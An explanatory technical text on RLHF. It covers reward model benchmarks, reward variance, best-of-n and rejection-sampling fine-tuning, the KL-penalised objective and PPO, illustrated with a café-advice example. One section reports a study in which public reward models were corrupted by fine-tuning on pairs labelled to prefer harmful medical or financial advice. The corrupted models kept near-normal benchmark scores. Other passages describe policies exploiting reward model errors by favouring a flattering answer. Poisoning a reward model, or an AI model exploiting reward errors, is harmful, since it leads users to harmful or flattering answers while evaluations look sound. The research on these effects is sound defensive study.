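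They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. These started from Meta's own Llama assistant, while the policy started from a supervised version of Tülu 3, though both descend from the same pretrained model. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those in the reinforcement-learning stage also made results worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

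Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had found a similar difference in a simulation. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the *gold reward model*, which stands in for human raters, while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with best-of-n results and at 0.64 with PPO results. Reward models of almost equal accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Testing with more answers per prompt improved the prediction of these results, which supports the four-answer format of RewardBench 2.

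Other studies found weaker links or none. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and got the best policy from the largest, but a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

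The explanation is probably partly statistical, because when all the candidates are decent, their scores differ little and other influences outweigh the difference. The cultural results also suggest that a benchmark should resemble the task the reward model will be used for. Neither point explains why best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ so much.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

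Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer available. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy currently gives:

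reward variance = average, over answers y drawn from π, of ( r(x, y) − average score )²

The simplest policy analysed has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. Ignoring the KL penalty, an update changes each parameter in proportion to π(y | x) × ( r(x, y) − average score ). If the likely answers all have nearly the same score, the update barely changes any of the parameters.

The café's reward model scores A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but its scores have a variance of 0.61. Suppose a second reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.05. It ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have a variance of only 0.0019. At the start of training, the flawed model raises the policy's average true quality more than 12 times as fast, because it moves probability away from A much more strongly. But with enough training, the flawed model would lead the policy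 to give only C, which has a true quality of 0.5, while the accurate one would lead it to B.

Razin and colleagues put all scores on a common scale to rule out differences that a developer could remove just by multiplying the second model's scores by 20. Rescaling doesn't help when most of a reward model's range separates ordinary answers from gibberish that the policy never produces. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long.

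The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with a gold reward model in place of raters. The learned reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own answers. Another reward model was a copy of the gold model with the same rankings but flattened scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
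|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with flattened scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly when trained with the flattened model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but produce slow improvement, so the negative correlation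 with accuracy may not hold in general. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the gold score levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with training on the gold score itself, and could fall.

The table also shows that a public benchmark can mislead. A test on other models' answers would rank the first reward model last, although it had the highest variance and was the most accurate of the learned models on the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own answers. But their reward models differed only in the amount of label noise, which would lower accuracy on all kinds of answers.

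Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single reward model suits every policy. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, the best choice changed from one policy to another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues had poor results with reward models from a different starting point.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend the argument by asking which mistakes do damage. Scoring A at −1 instead of 0 would do little harm, since A is below average and loses probability anyway. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect. Some errors even help. If C were much more common than B, a policy trained on true quality could linger on C, because C is better than average and turns up so often. A reward model that wrongly gave C a low score would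 get the policy to B sooner. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Reward models that write a judgement first

Some reward models are language models that write out an assessment before giving a score or naming the best answer. General-purpose models can do this without special training. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests them on RewardBench 2 by showing them all four answers in random order, sometimes with written guidance on how to judge. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics, well above the 77.6% of the best single-number model, but it scored lower overall. A written judgement also lets developers check the judge's reasons. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges whose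 choices matched human preferences in HelpSteer3 between 73% and 76% of the time. Within that narrow range, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them, while a score that also took account of whether the judge's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. A judge can evidently pick the right answer for a bad reason, which seems to matter once a policy produces answers unlike those in the test.

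### Corrupted reward models

A reward model can also do well on a benchmark after someone has tampered with it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. Each pair had one answer with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and the harmful one was labelled as better. Before this training, neither model preferred the harmful answer in any of the 799 test pairs. After training on the medical pairs, the model built on Llama preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of test pairs from the seven other subjects, such as law and home safety. After training on the financial pairs, it did so in 97.3%.

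Its score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, to 79.0% after the financial training and 78.5% after the medical. Both corrupted versions still beat the untouched model built on Qwen, which scored 77.9%. Scores on the safety part of the benchmark fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points respectively, but a developer who saw only the final figures would have little reason to suspect a problem.

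Training on a narrow subject doesn't have this effect by itself. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the labels favoured the politer one. That model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, but its scores bunched together, and the average lead of sound over harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. The harmful training caused similar bunching and also moved harmful advice ahead of sound advice.

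The preference for harmful answers carried over less to questions unlike the training data. On open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored or what to wish for, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. The underlying language models were also harder to corrupt. Direct preference optimisation on the same 1,000 pairs raised the Llama assistant's preference for harmful advice from 25% to 67–71%.

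Many teams download reward models from public sites and use them without further training, so Puri and Prakash consider this kind of tampering a realistic risk. A developer who thought to test the model on pairs of sound and harmful advice like theirs would detect the tampering quickly.

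## Fine-tuning on the answers the reward model scores highest

Once developers trust a reward model, they can use its scores to improve the policy through rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which adds little to their existing training setup.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and draw n answers to each from the supervised model.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the others.
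4. Fine-tune on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss, as if people had written them.

Developers can then sample new answers from the new model and repeat the process. The method is called rejection sampling, after a statistical technique that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some draws so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the idea to John von Neumann in 1951. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the language-model version as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, with no standard implementation.

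For the café prompt with n = 4, the general tips, answer A, win only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The flattering answer C wins whenever it is drawn. All four draws miss it with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so C wins 59% of the time and the blunt answer B wins the remaining 35%. A policy that reproduced these winners exactly would raise the average score from 0.70 to 1.53 and the average true quality from 0.40 to 0.64. With a much larger n, almost every winner would be C and quality would fall back towards 0.5.

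Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y, and G(y) the share that score strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, the probability that y wins is

P_best(y | x) = F(y)^n − G(y)^n

For B, this is 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴, or 0.35.

Repeating the procedure compounds its effect. If the new policy gives A with probability 0.5⁴, a second round of four draws selects A with probability 0.5¹⁶, the same as taking the best of 16 answers from the original model. Two rounds take eight draws per prompt instead of 16, and three rounds reach best-of-64 with twelve. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that sampling from the latest model each round used samples far more efficiently than always sampling from the starting one.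 This arithmetic probably explains much of that result, although real fine-tuning never reproduces the distribution of selected answers this exactly.

### Best-of-n without training

A developer who skips the fourth step and shows the user the highest-scoring answer is using best-of-n sampling. Each reply then takes n times as much computation to generate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each reply.

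*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a reward model to pick the best of several answers but never fine-tuned on the winners, though it is often listed among systems that used rejection sampling. The model was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same supervised model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model did less well, at 58%, and adding it to best-of-64 brought little further benefit. The paper gives several possible reasons. With 64 attempts, the model could visit more websites, and the reward model could score the answers after seeing what each attempt had found. Reinforcement learning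 also made the answers less varied, so best-of-64 had less to choose from. Finally, most of the reward model's training data came from supervised and best-of-n answers, so its scores may have been more reliable on those.

Although best-of-n changes no parameters, it does change how likely each answer is, so its KL divergence from the supervised model is well defined. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

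The formula follows from the rule for P_best when each possible answer is very rare. Selection then multiplies an answer's probability by about n × F^(n−1). With n = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. The logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) × log F. The average of log F over the selected answers is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is log n − (n − 1)/n.

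Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound. It assumes that the n draws are all different, but when answers repeat, there are fewer distinct answers to choose from. In the café example with n = 4, the actual divergence is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. However large n is, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because selection can at most raise C's probability from 0.2 to 1.

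| n | Divergence by the formula | Actual divergence, café example | Highest possible win rate by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.56 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.47 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 1.61 nats | 98% |

The formula is accurate for replies of several paragraphs, because two draws are almost never identical. It can give far too high a value for a yes-or-no question, and a researcher who used it to compare best-of-n with another method would then overstate how far best-of-n had moved from the original model.

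The last column uses another result from Beirami and colleagues, that best-of-n can outscore a single answer from the original model in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons. Human raters prefer best-of-n answers much less consistently, as WebGPT's 68% shows. The reward model could still be accurate despite this gap, because it predicts that an answer leading by one point will lose 27% of the time with raters. Nakano and colleagues also found that a separate reward model, fitted to other comparisons, predicted the raters' preference for best-of-n answers well.

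The divergence of 3.17 nats also understates how much best-of-64 differs from the original model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n on the divergence in the opposite direction, which is averaged over the original model's answers instead of the winners. For n = 64, the bound is 58.8 nats. It is much larger because best-of-64 almost never gives answers from the lower half of the ranking, which the original model gave half the time. Losing those answers is harmless if they were bad, but it matters if the reward model ranked them low for their tone or brevity.

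Best-of-n achieves close to the highest reward score possible for a given divergence from the original model, so it is a hard baseline for any training method to beat.

### Choosing the settings

Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt as typical and warns that the selection becomes noisy with too few. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time will appear in 4% of batches of four, 15% of batches of 16 and 47% of batches of 64. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of the chat models it released that year, plots the average best and median scores for up to 100 answers per prompt. The best score keeps rising with more answers while the median stays level. Meta interprets the difference between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers, though the plot measures only the reward model's scores, not true quality.

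The sampling temperature controls how varied the answers are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. Higher temperatures make those probabilities more even, and lower ones make the most likely tokens even more likely. Lambert suggests 0.7 to 1.0. Meta found that the best temperature changed during training, so the team had to readjust it between rounds. For a model that had already been through RLHF, temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3 gave the highest scores among 10 to 100 answers, presumably because earlier training had narrowed the range of answers and more randomness was needed to widen it.

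Developers also have to decide whether to keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept if choosing per prompt | Kept if choosing the top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
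| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Choosing the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, rather than the best answer to each prompt, avoids training on the least bad of four poor answers, but Lambert notes that it can favour easy prompts. It also relies on comparing scores between prompts, and a reward model's training doesn't make those scores comparable.

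When training takes several rounds, each round can continue from the latest model or restart from an earlier one. The tool kit described in *OpenRLHF* (2024) fine-tunes the current model, as did ReST (reinforced self-training), a 2023 method that mixed human-written answers into the data and raised the score an answer needed with each pass of fine-tuning. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents a variant, ReST-EM, that draws answers from the latest model but always fine-tunes the original pretrained one, which limits drift and overfitting to the task. It also leaves out human-written answers, on the grounds that they may be hard to get and aren't always the best to learn from. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* describes a compromise that iterates first, collecting the best of 32 answers along the way, then trains the starting model on the whole collection with extra measures against forgetting.

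Up to the third version of its chat model, Meta trained each round only on the highest-scoring answers from the round before. Scores kept improving, but forgetting made the third version worse at some things, such as composing rhyming lines. The likely cause is that each round's data came only from the latest model, so when the model got worse at a skill, the next training set had fewer good examples of it. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reports a considerable improvement, without publishing figures.

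None of these choices matters much if the reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones on the prompts at hand. As a simple control, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends training a second model on the same number of answers picked at random. If the model trained on the top-scored answers doesn't beat it, the reward model or the batch of answers isn't helping. The control is useful because fine-tuning a model on its own output can change it even without selection, for instance by sharpening its probabilities when the sampling temperature is below 1.

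### How developers have used it

OpenAI's first widely used version of this method relied on people instead of a reward model to pick the samples. According to OpenAI's model index, the company trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which it offered to customers in 2022, by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Using human ratings directly avoids the reward model's errors, but a person must read every training example, and a prompt adds nothing to the training data if none of its answers gets a 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes OpenAI's switch to reinforcement learning (PPO) with a reward model for the next model, davinci-003.

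Llama 2 is the best-documented large system built on the method. Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring answers. The smaller models therefore learned partly from a stronger model, and Meta left the effect of this for later study. Until the fourth version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning was the only method that used the reward model's scores. After that, Meta ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. When scored by Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version. These reward models may well favour a model trained on their scores, as Meta acknowledges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version's lead was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of comparisons. Meta also kept collecting new comparisons and refitting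 its reward models, so these results can't show how much of the gain came from the fine-tuning method.

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, argued for separating sampling from training. A developer can generate and score all the answers first and train afterwards, which takes less memory than PPO and allows answers from any source. The developer can also read the selected answers before training, which *RAFT* presents as protection against reward hacking. This does help with faults that a reader would notice, such as gibberish or whole sentences copied from the source. It helps less with C in the café example, which a tired reader might approve as readily as the raters did.

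The method is still in use, often on a narrower task or between stages of reinforcement learning. The developers of *Helios* (2025), a language model for questions about energy systems, used the classic version. They fitted a reward model to pairs of answers, ranked candidates with it, and fine-tuned on the top ones for five passes. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a different order for models trained to reason at length. Developers run reinforcement learning first, then sample from the trained policy, filter the results and mix them with existing supervised data, often to a total of around 800,000 examples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images for agents in the physical world, was trained in this order because its developers considered reinforcement learning too expensive to scale up. After one stage of it, they sampled four lines of reasoning per question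 from the policy, filtered them for correct answers and other criteria, and obtained about a million examples. They trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these, then began a second stage of reinforcement learning from that copy. Selection depended mainly on checkable answers, so it avoided many of the problems of a reward model fitted to human preferences.

### Distilling best-of-n into one model

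Generating n answers to every question is wasteful if a single model could learn to give the highest-scoring one directly. Training a model to do this is called distillation, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning is its simplest form. It isn't very efficient, because each prompt yields only one highest-scoring answer, and the model has to infer the whole distribution of such answers from these examples.

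The formula for P_best gives a more direct training target. Selection multiplies the probability of a rare answer by about n × F^(n−1), so a developer who can estimate where an answer ranks among the model's own answers can calculate how much its probability should rise or fall. This applies to answers that selection would reject as well as those it would keep. With n = 4, answers above roughly the 63rd percentile should become more likely and those below it less likely. Like best-of-n itself, the target depends only on the order of the scores.

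Several methods build on this target, including BoNBoN (2024), BOND and variational best-of-n (both 2025). Beirami and colleagues point out that these methods also use the fact that the formula for P_best still works when n isn't a whole number. Sampling requires a whole number of answers, but a policy can be trained towards the distribution that the formula gives for n = 2.5, so the strength of the selection becomes a continuous setting. Distillation can't improve on its target, however. The reward model favours C, so a perfectly distilled best-of-64 policy would give C to nearly everyone who asked about a café.

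### What the discarded answers could have taught

If the model generates 16 answers per prompt, rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards 15 of them. As with human demonstrations, the supervised loss doesn't rank the discarded answers or account for how much better the chosen one scored. Reinforcement learning can use the scores of all the answers, and developers can also pair the best answer with discarded ones for direct preference training.

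The losses are greatest on prompts that the model usually gets wrong. Davis (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, shows that when answers are marked simply right or wrong, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several reinforcement-learning algorithms all raise the probability of a correct answer. The methods increase different functions of that probability, so they weight hard and easy prompts differently. Davis also notes that they all need a correct answer from either the model or the developer before training on correct answers can begin.

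*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in a controlled experiment. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The task was to apply a chain of arithmetic steps to a range of whole numbers, and a program checked the results, without human ratings or a reward model. Both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. In the comparison on prompts of mixed difficulty, both used the same 100 prompts and 19,200 sampled answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew all of its answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and was tuned by a search over learning rates and numbers of passes.

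| Model | Accuracy on 300 test problems | Accuracy on the 100 hardest of these |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 23–30% (range over three prompt sets) |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 58.0% |

Most of GRPO's gain came from the hard problems, and the fine-tuning data may explain why fine-tuning on correct answers didn't achieve the same gain. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 prompts but produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Keeping every correct answer fills the training set mostly with answers to problems the model can already solve. Keeping only the best answer to each prompt, as Meta did, would avoid this imbalance, and Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

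Using fresher samples also appeared to help. On a selected set of prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each drawing from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. The remaining 7.7 points reflect the other differences between the methods, including the use of failed answers, a higher learning rate and 300 refreshes of the sampling model instead of three. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Re-running a test on a different machine could shift accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the benefit of the extra rounds is uncertain.

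Other researchers have found much smaller differences. Chaudhry recounts that Xiong and colleagues reported in 2025 that RAFT performed about as well as GRPO and PPO, and that GRPO's main advantage came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. Their filtered method drew new samples at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 prompts, while Chaudhry's had at most 100 prompts. Both results could hold if rejection-sampling fine-tuning works well with many prompts and fresh samples but poorly without them. Also in 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched GRPO. Rewarding only right answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would. This suggests that the discarded answers are useful for training, particularly for keeping the policy's output varied.

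All of this concerns problems with checkable answers, and the recent evidence for open-ended requests is thinner. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline in which a model rated its own answers and then trained on the ones it rated highest. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat answers, rose only from 8.73% to 9.58%. The method might do better with a reward model fitted to human comparisons, which is probably a better guide than a model's ratings of its own answers.

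### Fine-tuning conditioned on a rating

Another way to keep the bad answers is to label them. In rating-conditioned fine-tuning, developers put each answer's rating into the prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer given that rating. For the café question, the model would learn to give A when the prompt includes a score of 0 and C when it includes a 2. When using the trained model, the developer always asks for a high score. *OpenRLHF* gives the example of SteerLM, which trains on several ratings per answer so that whoever runs the model can adjust different qualities separately. With one rating for usefulness and another for flattery, a developer could ask for high usefulness and low flattery, and hope to get B.

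The loss is still the supervised one, and every answer can be used for training, since a bad answer with an accurate rating is a correct example of what a low rating means. The benefit comes from generalisation between prompts. If the model learned each prompt in isolation, asking for the top rating would only reproduce the answers that had earned it, with much the same result as training on those answers alone. Mistaken ratings remain a problem. If the reward model gives C the top score, a user who asks for top-rated advice will still get an answer that begins by praising their vision.

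## Reinforcement learning from the supervised model

Reinforcement learning also uses the answers that rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards, and developers add an explicit penalty for diverging from the supervised model.

### One round of training

Training starts from a copy of the supervised model and repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
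3. The training program subtracts a penalty that depends on how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the supervised model.
4. An update makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 512 answers per round and about 256,000 in all. That makes 500 rounds, with roughly eight answers to each of the 31,000 prompts. The reward for one answer is

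R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the penalty, in which π_SFT is a frozen copy of the supervised model and β (beta) is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of drift from that model. The policy is trained to maximise the average of R over the prompts and its own answers. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so the objective is the average score minus β times the divergence.

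Suppose β is 1 and training has so far moved the probabilities of the café answers A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4. The flattering answer, C, is now twice as likely as before, so its penalty is log 2, or 0.69, and its reward is 1.31 instead of 2. Answer A, the general tips, is half as likely as before, so the logarithm is negative and A gets a bonus of 0.69. This makes the policy less likely to drop answers that the supervised model often gave.

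### The best policy for a given penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_SFT(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

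Substituting this into the formula for R cancels the supervised model's probability and leaves

average R = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the average is highest when π equals π*. (DPO begins from the same expression for the score.)

With β = 1, the café answers have weights of 0.5 × e⁰, 0.3 × e¹ and 0.2 × e², or 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the second row of this table:

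| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.32 nats |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.92 nats |

At the optimum for β = 1, all three answers earn a reward of 1.03 after the penalty. None is better than average, so further training changes nothing. Always giving C would earn 2 − log 5, or 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 that the supervised model earns without further training. Halving β raises the average score by 0.41 but barely changes true quality, because most of the extra probability goes to the answer that the reward model overrates.

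Dividing by Z cancels any constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt, so only the differences between those scores matter, as in the reward model's training.

Developers set β well below 1. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At 0.02, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e⁵⁰. Such a large factor is reasonable because the probabilities of long answers vary widely. If each of an answer's 100 tokens is a third less likely than the corresponding token of another answer, the whole answer is about e⁴⁰ times less likely, and a lead of 0.8 points offsets that. InstructGPT's raters gave the best marks to policies trained with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor marks when it was 0 or 2.

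Training doesn't necessarily reach the optimal policy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at the same average reward. Raters found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but the trained policy had diverged further from the supervised model. An optimal policy would have diverged as little as possible for its average reward, so some of this divergence wasn't needed to reach that reward.

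### Why the supervised model is both start and anchor

The policy learns only from answers it gives. If the supervised model gave the blunt answer B once in 10,000 tries, B would almost certainly not appear in eight tries at the café prompt, and the policy could learn to be blunt only from other prompts. The formula for π* has a stricter version of this limitation, because an answer with zero probability under the supervised model stays at zero however high its score. The RLHF Book says that RLHF needs a strong starting point and can't solve every problem alone.

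The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much the starting model can contribute. The developers of Beam, a language model, improved their supervised model over several iterations before reinforcement learning. Its rating on their internal test rose by about 100 Elo points (a scale borrowed from chess), which corresponds to winning 37% of comparisons with a fixed opponent instead of 24%. The exact recipe may matter less once the model is decent. Ouyang and colleagues tried starting models with one or two passes through the demonstrations and different amounts of pretraining text. The results varied little, though a 10% share of pretraining text did best.

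The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model, and so to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, but it may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL penalties have become less common as developers turned to training on problems with checkable answers, and many developers drop them entirely. That seems reasonable, since a program that checks a sum remains just as reliable when the policy's style changes, while a learned preference score may not.

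### Proximal policy optimisation

For real prompts, nobody can calculate π*, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. Developers therefore use sampled answers to move the model towards it. PPO, which both OpenAI teams used, was long the standard algorithm for this.

Whether a reward is good depends on what the policy usually gets on that prompt. A reward of 1 is good if the policy usually gets 0.7 and poor if it usually gets 1.5. PPO therefore trains a *value function*, a network that reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. A token's *advantage* is roughly how much the reward after it exceeds the value function's prediction. If C's opening compliment raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 1.9, the compliment gets most of the credit and the later sentence about the rent gets little. The reward model's score arrives only with the last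 token, but the training program can apply the KL penalty at each token, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The value function has the same form as the reward model, a language model that outputs one number, so developers usually start it as a copy of the reward model. This gives it a rough initial estimate of which answers score highly. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a single network for the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues later compared the two designs and found that separate networks earned clearly higher rewards but took more memory. They suggested that early updates to the value function can partly destroy what a shared network learned in pretraining.

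Sampling answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. By the later updates, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and large steps become risky. PPO handles this by clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Each update tries to increase

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. A good token that had a probability of 0.10 when sampled earns nothing extra for rising above 0.12, and a bad one earns nothing extra for falling below 0.08. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole of training.

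Even with these precautions, PPO is sensitive to its settings. Ouyang and colleagues tried a tenfold range of learning rates on their two smaller models. When they didn't mix in pretraining text, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. That rate is about the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

### Benchmark losses and the pretraining term

Training on customers' requests made the InstructGPT models worse at some tasks that the customers seldom asked for. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding another term to the objective:

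average R + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

The second average is the log-likelihood of passages from GPT-3's original training data, weighted by γ (gamma), which is set to 27.8. This version is called PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it. It used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

The results below are for the models with 175 billion parameters, with some worked examples in each prompt:

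| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The pretraining term removed most of the loss in benchmark performance, and raters liked the models about as much with it as without it. But without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score still fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for PPO-ptx. The supervised baseline scored about the same, at 15.8, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Even with the pretraining term, training the smallest model for twice as long pushed its DROP and SQuADv2 scores slightly below GPT-3's again.

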